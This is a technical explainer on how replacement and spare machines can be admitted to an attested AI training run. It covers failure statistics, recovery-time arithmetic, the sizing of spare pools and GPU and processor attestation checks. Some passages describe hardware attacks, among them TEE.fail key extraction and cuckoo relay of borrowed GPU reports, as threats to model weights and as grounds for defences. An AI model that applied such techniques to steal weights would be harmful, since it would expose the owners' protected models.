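# Admitting replacement machines and hot spares into an attested AI training run

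## What an attested training run is and why it keeps needing new machines

An attested training run is an AI training job in which every machine must prove its hardware and software state before it receives any secrets, such as the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or the keys that decrypt them. Large runs often lose machines, so replacements must pass this check throughout the run. Meta trained its language model Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic of training, and recorded 466 interruptions during one 54-day stretch. Meta had planned 47 of them, for things like firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every 3.1 hours.

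Meta sorted those 419 unexpected interruptions by cause. Faulty GPUs caused 148, faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Meta's table gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1%, which Data Center Dynamics repeated, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The table's counts add up to 419, so the percentage is probably wrong. Meta's figure of 58.7% for all GPU problems seems to have the same error; the counts give 64%.

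One broken GPU out of 16,384 can stop the whole run because training of this kind is synchronous. In each step, every GPU processes its share of the data, often with only a slice of the model in its memory, and then the GPUs exchange gradients, which are used to correct the weights. No GPU can start the next step until that exchange is complete, so a dead one leaves all the others waiting. The job can't simply drop the dead GPU and carry on, either. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, explain that the communication software typically needs the full list of members at startup. After a failure, every member goes back to the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) and rebuilds its connections. Their own design, built at Meta, stops only the affected group of a few thousand GPUs while the other groups keep training,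 but that group still needs a working machine to replace the failed one.

Hardware has become somewhat more reliable since Llama 3, or operators have become better at weeding out bad parts. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a later job with about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 figures work out to roughly 3.8, at eight GPUs per server. But jobs have grown enough to cancel out this improvement, and Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Some interruptions don't require a replacement machine, since a software bug needs a fix and a reboot cures many operating-system faults. But hardware caused 78% of the interruptions on the 32,000-GPU job, so a run that lasts months will need many replacements.

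### How a machine proves its state

The administrator of a host computer can read the memory of an ordinary virtual machine running on it, including any model weights. A confidential virtual machine prevents this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that each confidential virtual machine gets its own temporary key, and circuitry inside the processor encrypts whatever the machine writes to memory, so the host's software can read only ciphertext. Recent NVIDIA GPUs extend the protected zone to the accelerator and encrypt the traffic between processor and GPU.

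With encryption alone, a remote party can't tell whether a machine is running the approved training software or a doctored copy that sends the weights elsewhere. Attestation lets them check. The machine sends signed measurements of itself, and a separate service compares them with approved values.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) follows one machine through the whole path. The setting is a GPU rental network rather than a training run, but the mechanism carries over. Anonymous owners supply the hardware, and the platform trusts none of them. Before launch, the platform prepares a disk image with the operating system and GPU drivers and encrypts it with a random key unique to that virtual machine. It also calculates the boot measurements the machine should produce. It sends the key and the expected measurements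 to a key broker, a service that releases the key only to a machine that has passed attestation.

The machine then boots, and the processor's measurement registers record a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the firmware, the operating system kernel and the small file system used in early boot. A change to any of these changes the fingerprint. Before the operating system has fully started, a small program collects the measurements in a signed statement, called a quote, and sends it to the key broker. The broker passes the quote to Intel's attestation service to confirm it is authentic, and checks the measurements against the expected ones. If they match, the broker releases the disk key in a form that only this virtual machine can use. If they don't match, the broker withholds the key, the disk stays encrypted and the launch halts, which engineers call failing closed.

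The general vocabulary for all this comes from RFC 9334, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define three main roles:

- The *attester* is the machine that has something to prove. It produces evidence, meaning the signed measurements.
- The *verifier* judges that evidence against reference values (the approved measurements) and issues a result.
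- The *relying party* acts on the result, for instance by letting a device onto a network or handing over a key.

One service can play more than one role. For example, the key broker in the rental network is a relying party, but it also does part of the verifier's job because it holds the expected measurements and makes the comparison itself.

Birkholz and colleagues also explain why measurements taken at boot can be trusted. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the kernel. Each layer's measurement is recorded before that layer runs, and the design has to prevent the layer from altering the record afterwards. Trust in the whole chain therefore depends on the code in read-only memory, which the manufacturer has to vouch for.

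The processor's report covers what booted, and the GPU produces a separate report. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on a confidential AI system, the GPU's report lets a relying party confirm that NVIDIA made the chip and that it is running in confidential mode. The rental network releases the disk key on the processor's evidence alone, then checks the GPU's report after boot, before the machine may take on work. A training run that copied this design would have to withhold the weights until it had also checked the GPU's report.

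The attested unit can be something other than a virtual machine, and it can be larger than a single server. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported that in October 2026 NVIDIA launched a version of its confidential computing for dedicated physical servers, alongside the existing ones for virtual machines and containers. NVIDIA's Blackwell servers protect up to eight GPUs together, while its *Confidential AI Solutions* page describes a rack in which 72 GPUs and 36 processors form one security domain. In such a system, the unit admitted to the run may be the whole rack.

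### What the admission policy protects, and from whom

The admission policy is the set of written rules that set out which machines may join the run and what proof they must provide. It most obviously protects the weights. GPUs cannot compute on ciphertext, so the weights must be unencrypted in GPU memory during training. For the purposes of the policy, a machine that has received the key can read everything the key decrypts. The same is true of the training data and the code.

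The policy also protects the integrity of the updates. Every member's gradients go into a sum that all members then apply to their weights, so a single machine sending subtly false numbers can alter every copy of the model. Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, describes a demonstration by NVIDIA and the security firm Eclypsium of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without conventional security tools detecting it. The demonstration makes the threat more than hypothetical, but it doesn't show how often such attacks happen, and Eclypsium sells protection against them.

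Confidential computing is mainly meant to protect against a hostile administrator of the host. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who may control the boot firmware, the host operating system and the software that manages virtual machines, and who can watch or alter the traffic between processor and GPU.

They also assume someone who can tamper with the hardware line-up by loading different firmware onto a GPU, moving it from one confidential virtual machine to another, or removing it. The defence against counterfeit GPUs is good. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a private signing key that the manufacturer fuses into each chip and that no software ever sees, so a counterfeit has no such key to sign with. But a *genuine* GPU from somewhere else can sign valid evidence about itself, so the policy must name the particular devices it accepts in order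 to exclude it. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a verifier can trust everything a manufacturer vouches for, or only devices that the owner has individually listed.

The hardest case is a technician with physical access. Gu and colleagues include physical access to the host in their threat model, but exclude sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, is more sceptical and argues that such protected environments are designed against attackers who work through software, so the physical setting needs a separate judgement. This seems right, and it fits the advice in RFC 9334 that an owner may trust a device on its own premises and refuse an identical one in somebody else's building. The policy therefore needs facts that attestation cannot supply, above all where each device is and who has physical access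 to it.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A machine that passes has shown that approved software started on genuine hardware in the required mode, but not that the software is any good. Birkholz and colleagues speak of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and what counts as good changes as flaws are found. Gu and colleagues cite a long series of security flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines that call for firmware updates, so a measurement that deserved approval in January may no longer deserve it in June.

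Attestation also doesn't show whether the chip computes correctly. Some faulty chips return wrong numbers without raising any error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it. On the later 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption to seven servers. The investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults, cites Google's estimate of one corruption event every week or two while training its Gemini models, and notes that heavy training loads can expose defects that factory tests miss.

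Nothing in these accounts suggests that the bad servers had the wrong firmware or software, so they would presumably have passed attestation. A replacement therefore needs a health test as well as an attestation check. Meta tests a server by running the same short training job on it repeatedly, with every source of randomness removed, and looking for results that differ.

Availability is outside the guarantee too. Whoever controls the host can switch the machine off, and confidential computing does nothing to prevent it.

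### Why recovery and admission pull apart

Engineers who run large training jobs have good reason to replace machines quickly. At ByteDance, an automated recovery system handled 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones in three months, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). The system removes suspect machines without first working out exactly which part has failed, because a precise diagnosis can leave thousands of GPUs idle. By the same logic, the best replacement is whichever healthy machine is available soonest.

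The admission policy forbids that. The machine must pass attestation before it gets any secrets, and a healthy machine can still be refused because its firmware is a version behind or the verifier is unreachable. NVIDIA describes the attestation handshake as typically a one-time event at startup, which is a fair description for a service that answers users' questions. In a training run, the handshake happens again each time a replacement machine starts up.

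It is hard to find out how much time this adds. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential mode slowed training by 10 to 13% on a single eight-GPU server, but they did not measure attestation, the startup of the confidential virtual machine or traffic between servers. Meta's breakdown of recovery time covers finding a replacement, reconnecting, reloading and the slow first step, but not attestation. No frontier lab appears to have published an account of confidential computing and failure recovery together, so any estimate has to combine figures from separate systems.

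An operator under pressure might let the replacement in at once and check it afterwards. But if the check fails after the machine has received a key, the operator can expel the machine but cannot recover weights that someone has already copied. An attacker who controls a host can also crash a member at any time to trigger a lax emergency rule.

Meta attributed about 78% of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. If each of these had brought in a new server, about 330 of the run's 2,048 servers, or 16%, would have joined partway through the 54 days. The true figure was surely lower, because some faults were in the network and some servers probably failed more than once, but a single bad replacement is enough to undermine the attestation.

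Every procedure in the following sections should therefore require a replacement to meet every condition that an original member met. The replacement must match the same reference values, supply evidence from the same components, pass the same check for revoked devices and follow the same rule for releasing keys. These conditions are a minimum, and the owner may well require more of a machine just back from repair. A machine must prove that it meets them before it receives a secret, but they don't specify when that work must begin, so a spare can do much of it before anything has failed.

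## How fast recovery must be and how many spares to keep

How much of that work a spare should finish in advance depends on how much waiting slows the run. Engineers measure this with the effective training time ratio (ETTR), which is productive training time divided by elapsed time. If a run has an ETTR of 0.9, a tenth of its elapsed time was unproductive. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2025) counts three kinds of waste while a job is running: saving checkpoints, restarting after a failure, and repeating the work done since the last checkpoint. It also counts time spent queueing for machines, which matters in a shared research cluster but much less for a run with its own hardware.

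For a long job that hardly ever queues, they arrive at this approximation:

ETTR ≈ (1 − (u + t/2) / M) / (1 + w/t)

Here M is the mean time between failures, u is the restart time, t is the interval between checkpoints, and w is the delay that saving one checkpoint adds. The t/2 appears because a failure can strike at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval's work. If saving a checkpoint costs almost nothing, the denominator is close to 1. Writing R for the full cost of one failure (the restart plus the repeated work) then leaves something very simple:

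share of time lost ≈ R / M

This only works while R is much smaller than M. Once recovery takes up a large part of the interval between failures, a second failure may well occur before the run has recovered from the first.

For the Llama 3 run, M was 11,135 seconds, or about 3.1 hours. For a job on 131,072 GPUs, Kokolis and colleagues project 0.23 hours, or 828 seconds. The table applies the formula to both intervals, for three recovery times:

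| Recovery time | Time lost at one failure per 11,135 s | Time lost at one failure per 828 s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 0.18% | 2.4% |
| 88 s | 0.79% | 10.6% |
| 388 s | 3.5% | 47% |

The 20 seconds comes from *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which built a system that swaps in a prepared standby machine and tested it on 1,024 GPUs. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) measured the 88 seconds on 64 GPUs, using a partly initialized spare and in-memory checkpoints. The 388 seconds is for an ordinary restart at 8,192 GPUs. The three figures aren't quite comparable, because the 88 seconds includes 53 seconds of repeating lost work and the other two exclude that time.

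The formula stops being reliable well below 47%, but any reasonable calculation would still give a bad figure. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues put recovery at 10 of the 18 minutes between failures, which leaves only 44% of the time for training.

By the same formula, a run can lose at most 334 seconds per failure at the Llama 3 interval to keep ETTR at 0.97, but only 25 seconds at the projected one. If the whole run waits a minute after each failure for a replacement to pass attestation, that wait alone takes up 0.5% of the run in the first case and 7% in the second.

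The 828 seconds may be too pessimistic. It assumes 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day, the rate Kokolis and colleagues found on one of Meta's research clusters, which used an older generation of GPU. The rate was 2.34 on a sister cluster and 2.3 in Meta's later 32,000-GPU job. At 2.3, a job with 131,072 GPUs would fail about every 38 minutes, and 388-second restarts would take up 17% of its time. But Salpekar and colleagues' figure of 18 minutes between failures for 100,000 GPUs implies about 6.4 failures per 1,000 eight-GPU servers a day, so it would be unwise to plan on the lower rate.

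### Where the time goes in an ordinary restart

Lao and colleagues obtained a breakdown of the 388 seconds (6.47 minutes) from one of the largest cloud providers. It's an average over production jobs with 8,192 GPUs:

| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Stop the job and clean up | 31 |
| Remove faulty machines, then choose and prepare replacements | 90 |
| Load the checkpoint | 94 |
| Set up communication between the GPUs | 65 |
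| Warm up | 108 |

Warming up means allocating GPU memory, compiling code on first use and starting the program that feeds in training data.

The table doesn't include attestation. In an attested run, a replacement would have to pass attestation after the scheduler chooses it and before it loads the checkpoint, because the checkpoint contains the weights. A cold machine would also have to boot its confidential virtual machine before attestation. A spare that has already booted and passed attestation should remove both steps from the wait, along with much of the 90 seconds for rescheduling.

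The other stages get slower as runs grow. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up communication took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Finding a replacement took up to five minutes when the job released all its GPUs and requested a new set. Reserving a few standbys cut this time sharply. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. So 388 seconds would be optimistic for a job with 131,072 GPUs.

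The breakdown also assumes that somebody already knows which machine failed. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, a failure with a clear error message typically took about a minute to detect and another 2 to 15 minutes to locate. ByteDance's automated inspections now detect a lost GPU in 10 seconds and a dead network switch in 60. But when a run starts producing invalid numbers, finding the cause and restarting still takes 71 minutes on average.

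For these reasons, real runs lose far more time per failure than the restart alone takes. Lockwood, in notes on the Llama 3 run, gives its uptime as 90%, or about 17 minutes lost for each of the 466 interruptions. ByteDance reached an ETTR of up to 97% on a three-month job with 9,600 GPUs and resolved 175 incidents, losing roughly 22 minutes to each. Adding a minute of attestation per failure would make little difference to either run. It becomes a serious problem when engineers have cut the other lost time to 20 or 30 seconds per failure, as they will need to for the largest runs.

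### ByteDance's rule for sizing the pool

A spare only saves time if one is available, so the operator has to decide how many to keep. ByteDance estimates from past records the chance that any one machine fails on a given day, and assumes that machines fail independently. The number of failures in a day then follows a binomial distribution. ByteDance sets the pool at the 99th percentile of that distribution, the smallest number of spares that covers all failures on at least 99 days in 100.

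For jobs of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 machines, the rule gives 2, 2, 3 and 4 spares. A daily failure rate of 0.12% per machine reproduces all four:

| Machines in the job | Spares | Days covered | Days covered with one spare fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2 | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 256 | 2 | 99.6% | 96.2% |
| 512 | 3 | 99.6% | 97.6% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 99.2% | 96.4% |

Only rates between about 0.117% and 0.125% fit the whole table, so ByteDance's estimate was probably very close to 0.12% per machine per day. That is a plausible failure rate. ByteDance removed machines in 143 incidents on the three-month job, or 0.13% per machine per day, though the rate for a one-month job on the same cluster was 0.22%. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, and 0.12% a day is 3.6% a month, which is within that range.

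The pool of spares grows much more slowly than the job. A job with eight times as many machines needs only twice as many spares, because good and bad luck average out over a larger group.

Llama 3 had a higher interruption rate, 0.38% per server per day, or 7.8 interruptions a day across its 2,048 servers. The rule gives 15 spares if every interruption is treated as a dead server, and 12 if only the 78% that Meta attributed to hardware are counted. Across 19 large ByteDance jobs, restarting on the same machines cured 22.7% of failures, which also points to 12 spares. Kim and colleagues cite a much smaller study, on 256 GPUs, in which restarting the processes could resolve 73% of failures. If that held for Llama 3, 6 spares would be enough. Twelve seems a sensible planning figure, and it is only 0.6% of the run's servers.

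Failure rates also change over time. Kokolis and colleagues found that one cluster's rate varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day over 11 months, partly because of a driver bug and a handful of servers with bad network links. At the highest rate, 2,048 servers would have about 36 failures a day and need about 50 spares under the rule. An operator should therefore repeat the calculation with recent data during the run.

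### Spares that fail their checks

ByteDance's rule is based on the assumption that every spare works when needed. In an attested run, the policy may refuse a healthy spare, for instance because its last check has expired. The pool therefore has to allow for uncertainty in both how many members fail and how many spares the policy will admit.

No operator appears to have published how often spares fail attestation, so suppose each has an independent 10% chance of being inadmissible. The 12 spares from the Llama 3 calculation then cover only 96.7% of days, and the pool runs short about once a month instead of about three times a year. Thirteen spares cover 98.2% of days and fourteen cover 99.1%, so the pool needs two more machines. Dividing 12 by 0.9 and rounding up gives the same answer and is good enough for rough planning.

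The assumption of independence matters a lot here, but it is weak because spares usually run the same firmware and rely on the same verifier. If a security notice disqualifies that firmware, all the spares become inadmissible at once, and a fifteenth identical spare would not help. If such shared failures occur on more than one day in a hundred, no pool of identical machines, however large, can meet the 99% target.

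Attestation can also slow down refilling the pool. ByteDance's rule counts failures over a single day, which is reasonable if the operator can replace a used spare within about a day. Suppose it takes three days to repair or deliver a machine, test it and enrol it as a spare. The Llama 3 pool then has to cover three days of failures, so it grows from 12 machines to about 29. Failed checks added only two machines, so speeding up enrolment may shrink the pool more than improving the pass rate.

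Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* also bases its estimate on the refill time. For a hypothetical cluster of a million GPUs in 125,000 servers, where 20 servers fail every hour and each takes a day to replace, it concludes that 480 spares suffice. But 480 is the average number of failures in a day, so that pool would run short about half the time. Meeting ByteDance's 99% standard would take around 530 spares, which is still only 0.4% of the servers.

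### What idle machines cost

Some operators keep far more than this. Lao and colleagues report that Alibaba holds back 6% of its GPUs, and that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs inside a cluster of 24,000. The Meta figure is weak evidence of how many spares it kept, because a cluster of that size would normally run other jobs too.

Alibaba's figure seems to come from the layout of its network. wuql20's notes on *Alibaba HPN* describe switches with 128 ports for working servers and 8 for backups, and 8 out of 136 is 5.9%. Each group of servers therefore has its own spares close by, which keeps communication fast. But splitting the pool requires more spares. By ByteDance's figures, eight separate groups of 128 machines need two spares each, or 16 in total, while a single group of 1,024 needs only 4. An admission policy that ties each spare to a particular building or network segment would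 also increase the number needed. Two spares per 128 machines is still only 1.6%, so Alibaba's reserve is generous by this standard.

In a run with 2,048 servers, one idle server wastes as much computing as stopping the whole run for 42 seconds a day. Lao and colleagues argue that standbys are easily worth this. They calculate that at 32,000 GPUs, using a single standby machine to cut recovery from 4.45 minutes to 20 seconds is worth as much as adding about 2,400 GPUs. This assumes that the 20 seconds they measured at 1,024 GPUs also holds at 32,000, which nobody has shown, but the gain is so large that a standby would still be worth keeping if the swap were much slower. The advantage disappears for small jobs. At about 1,000 GPUs, they project that using a standby would waste slightly more GPU time than two rival systems that keep none.

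In the Llama 3 example, the twelfth spare prevents a shortage on about 1.2% of days and takes the equivalent of 42 seconds from the run every day, so it is worth keeping only if a shortage would stall the run for about an hour or more. An ordinary run would probably recover faster, since ByteDance needed less than 13 minutes to requeue an entire job with 16,384 GPUs, so the 99% target looks excessive there. The target is easier to justify for an attested run, because setting up a new server from scratch can take hours, according to Epoch AI, and the server would then have to enrol and pass attestation.

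Epoch AI also suggests giving idle spares interruptible, low-priority work. This suits an attested run less well, because a spare that has run somebody else's program would probably need a reboot and a fresh attestation before it could join. ByteDance puts its standbys into a low-power sleep after they pass their self-checks and install their software, which wastes their computing capacity but leaves them in a known state.

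### Servers, trays and racks

These figures all assume that the operator replaces one server at a time. Kokolis and colleagues expect NVIDIA's GB200 systems to change the unit of repair from the server to the rack. According to Supermicro (2025), each rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four, plus nine units for the switches that connect them.

A run the size of Llama 3 would need far more spare GPUs if every failure took out a whole rack instead of one server. Twelve spare servers with eight GPUs each come to 96 GPUs, or 0.6% of the run. With racks, at the same failure rate per GPU, the operator would need about 12 spares, which come to 864 GPUs, or 5.3%.

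Keeping a spare tray inside each rack doesn't save anything, since one tray in 18 is 5.6% of the trays. It may still be the better arrangement, because the spare is already wired to its neighbours and the other 17 trays can stay in place. But a spare tray can't help when a switch fails. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* explains that in the similar GB300 rack, every GPU has a link to every switch chip, so a broken switch tray affects all 72 GPUs. Since NVIDIA treats the rack as one security domain, bringing in a spare tray might also require attesting the whole rack again.

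Google's older TPUv4 system has the same problem. Shou (2025) describes how it groups 64 of Google's AI chips into a cube and uses optical switches to keep a fault from spreading to other cubes. One fault can still disable the whole cube. Google's standby unit is therefore a whole cube, as Lao and colleagues report.

Even where the unit is a single server, several can fail at once. ByteDance allows for a switch failure that removes 32 machines, but it treats this as a less than 1% event and does not size its pool of four spares to cover it. Covering it for a job of 1,024 machines would take 32 spares, a reserve of about 3%. Preventing the loss may be cheaper. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites data from Alibaba in which 0.051% of these switches suffer a critical fault each month, and Alibaba connects each server to two of them so that losing one doesn't cut the server off.

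ByteDance's recovery method causes smaller group losses much more often. When a job hangs and the cause is unclear, the system removes a whole group of machines that work closely together, although usually only one or two are faulty. On the 9,600-GPU job, for example, it removes eight at a time, while the rule would provide about five spares. ByteDance resolved 15 incidents this way in three months, so if most of them removed eight machines, the pool would have been too small about once a week. An operator who uses this method should keep enough spares to replace at least one full group on top of the ordinary failures. Otherwise the run will regularly have to admit unprepared machines or continue with fewer machines.

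## Checking and enrolling a spare before it is needed

To enroll a spare, staff inspect the machine, record its identity, boot the approved software, and collect and check signed evidence from its parts. The operator then issues the machine a short-lived credential. This process is too slow to leave until a failure. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security firm CENSUS, describes a test on Google Cloud in which setting up a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU took about 20 minutes. That is about three times as long as an ordinary 388-second restart. Vendor documents and security research describe the individual steps for single servers, but not for a whole training run.

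### Inspecting the machine and recording its identity

Inspection comes first because attestation can't rule out physical tampering. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a paper on certifying software without disclosing it, describes the TEE.fail attack, in which an attacker inserts a device between the processor and its memory and extracts the key that signs attestation reports. The equipment costs under $1,000, and anyone with the key can forge the reports. The attacker could remove the device before delivery, so a clean inspection is weak evidence that the machine is safe unless the operator knows who has handled it since it left the factory.

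*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that this step might include. It is a preliminary draft of rules for protecting frontier models against the most capable states, written for a non-profit task force. It calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Under the draft, organisations should also test a sample of AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) before accepting them. The tests should confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

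Testing a sample of spares works well for finding a fault that affects a whole batch, but it is likely to miss a single doctored chip. The 12 spare servers in the Llama 3 example contain 96 GPUs, and testing ten GPUs would find a single doctored one only about 10% of the time. Every spare therefore needs its own inspection and its own health test, such as Meta's repeated short training job. The health test can run on dummy data because the machine has no secrets yet. The only signature at this stage is the operator's own, on the inspection record, and a pass means that the inspectors found nothing wrong.

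While staff have access to the machine, they should also record the permanent identities of its processor and GPUs. Each GPU has a certificate for its fused identity key, signed by one of NVIDIA's certificate authorities. Intel servers have a 16-byte identifier for the physical platform, according to *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft format for attestation results by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA. Some repairs may change these identities.

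For the GPU, staff should record the identity certificate rather than the attestation key, which signs the GPU's reports. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. A firmware update can therefore change this key while the identity stays the same.

Reading these identities on site matters because, over a network, an attacker could relay the answers of a different machine and the operator would enrol the wrong one. *SGXIO* (2017) recommended a similar precaution for an older kind of security chip, with the owner recording the chip's key when assembling the system. The rental platform of Patidar and colleagues can't do this because strangers own the hardware. Instead, it records the IP address from which a virtual machine first passes attestation, and refuses later requests from any other address. That makes it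 harder to move a virtual machine elsewhere, but it doesn't identify the hardware, because an IP address only identifies a network connection.

### Booting the approved image and collecting evidence

The operator then switches the GPUs to confidential mode, which takes effect only after a reset, and boots the approved image. Before the operating system can communicate with a GPU, circuitry on the chip checks that the GPU's firmware is authentic (Red Hat, 2026). NVIDIA signs the firmware, so passing this check proves that it came from NVIDIA but not that it is recent.

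The GPU driver needs the same care, because it sets up the encrypted session with the GPU and the GPU's attestation depends on the driver. A driver that has been tampered with could make everything the GPU reports unreliable. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends turning on Secure Boot, which blocks GPU drivers that the operating system's distributor hasn't signed.

Once the machine has booted, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the machine collects evidence. On an Intel server, the virtual machine can't sign its measurements in a form that outsiders can check. CENSUS explains that the virtual machine instead produces a local report and passes it to a quoting enclave, a protected program outside the virtual machine. The enclave signs the quote with the processor's attestation key. A second key, specific to that processor, certifies the attestation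 key, and the chain of certificates ends at Intel.

The quote contains measurements of Intel's security module, the virtual machine's initial firmware and the later boot stages. It also has 64 bytes for data that the virtual machine supplies. A valid quote proves that software with those measurements started on a genuine Intel processor, provided nobody has stolen the key.

The operator can't always calculate the expected measurements in advance. CENSUS matched one of the four boot-stage registers exactly and reproduced the firmware measurement with a Google tool, although the firmware's source code is partly closed. It did not calculate another register, because its value varies with events during boot. An operator could copy such a value from a reference machine it trusts, but this is weaker than calculating it.

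Each GPU signs its own report with its attestation key. According to Gu and colleagues, the report contains 64 measurement records and data that identify the driver and firmware versions. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root and queries an NVIDIA service to find out whether any has been revoked. It then downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of approved measurements and compares them with the report.

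Some network hardware can also attest. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network cards, the BlueField-3 and the NVLink 6 switch chip, and NVIDIA provides the approved measurements for them. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* describes a tool for collecting attestation evidence from an older generation of NVLink switch. Passing attestation shows that a card or switch is genuine and running approved firmware, but not which server it is connected to. If a network device can't attest, the run should treat it as hostile and encrypt all traffic through it.

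### Which GPU fields the policy should test

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines the fields in a GPU attestation result. An admission policy should test at least these:

| Field | Required value | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce match | True, and the nonce is the one the verifier sent | A replayed old report |
| Report signature and certificates | Verified, valid and not revoked | Counterfeit or withdrawn devices |
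| Measurement result (`measres`) | Success | Firmware or settings that differ from NVIDIA's list |
| Driver and firmware versions | On the operator's own approved list | Genuine versions with known flaws |
| Secure boot (`secboot`) | True | A GPU that starts without checking its firmware |
| Debug state (`dbgstat`) | Disabled | Debugging tools that might expose memory |
| Certificate warning | Empty | A device whose certificate NVIDIA has put on hold |
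| Device identity (`ueid`) | On the list of enrolled devices | A genuine GPU from somewhere else |

Intel's attestation service can check processors and GPUs together, and Intel (2026) calls the overall result the primary field for a pass or fail decision. That result isn't enough for a training run, because the verifier reads the version numbers from the GPU's report and fetches the approved measurements for those versions. A GPU with old, flawed firmware can therefore match the approved measurements for its version, unless NVIDIA has withdrawn them.

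The processor's result needs the same scrutiny. In the sample result that Kostal and colleagues provide, the overall status is "affirming", yet the entry for the Intel platform reads "OutOfDate" and lists two security advisories. The sample is only illustrative, but a policy that checked only the overall status would admit that machine. The policy should also refuse any virtual machine in debug mode, because the host can then read its private memory.

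NVIDIA's list has no separate field for confidential mode. Kostal and colleagues include a field for the purpose of the GPU's report, which would let a key broker reject a report made for routine fleet maintenance. CENSUS found that after every reboot, the virtual machine has to switch the GPU to a "ready" state before the GPU will run any work, and that the attestation report doesn't show this state. The enrolment software should therefore run a small job on each GPU as a final check.

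### How a genuine report can come from the wrong machine

A machine could pass all these tests with a report from a GPU in another building. Security researchers call this a cuckoo attack, in which an untrustworthy device forwards the verifier's requests to a trustworthy one and passes the answers off as its own. It can work because ordinary attestation checks that a genuine security chip exists but not that the chip is inside the machine in question, a distinction that *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes.

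Goodin (2025) reported in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that NVIDIA's GPUs do not tie their attestation reports to a particular virtual machine. The TEE.fail attack exploits this by borrowing a valid report from another GPU that the attacker runs. If a training run accepted a machine that presented a borrowed report, it could send its weights to an unprotected GPU.

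Using the same nonce for the processor and the GPU doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can forward the nonce too. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) analyses a similar attack, in which a host runs the virtual machine locally but sends all queries for its security chip to an honest machine elsewhere. The attack works only if the two machines' measurements match. In a training cluster they would match, because thousands of servers boot the same image.

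Putting both results in one document doesn't help either. Intel's service receives separate evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU, forwards the GPU's part to NVIDIA, and returns a single signed token. Intel's signature shows that both parts passed, but not that they belong together. Kostal and colleagues include an optional field for whether they do, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". A policy should require "true" and treat "unknown" or a missing field as a failure.

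### Putting the GPU report inside the processor's quote

Patidar and colleagues bind the evidence by nesting it. Their software collects the GPU report, combines it with details of the machine, and places the result in the part of the processor's quote reserved for the virtual machine's own data. That space is only 64 bytes, so in practice it would have to contain a hash of the GPU report, and the report itself would travel alongside. For an eight-GPU server, the hash could be:

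H = SHA-512(N ‖ R₁ ‖ … ‖ R₈ ‖ D ‖ K)

N is the verifier's nonce, R₁ to R₈ are the signed GPU reports, D is the list of device identities, and K is a public key that the virtual machine has just generated. The symbol ‖ means that the items are joined end to end. SHA-512 produces exactly 64 bytes. Patidar and colleagues don't mention K; the idea of including a key comes from Phala, whose software can put one in the same space. The exchange would run as follows:

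1. The verifier sends N to the machine.
2. Software in the virtual machine passes N to each GPU, and each GPU signs a report that contains it.
3. The software generates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory, and calculates H.
4. The quoting enclave signs a quote that contains H and the boot measurements.
5. The verifier checks the quote, recalculates H from the accompanying documents, and checks every GPU report.

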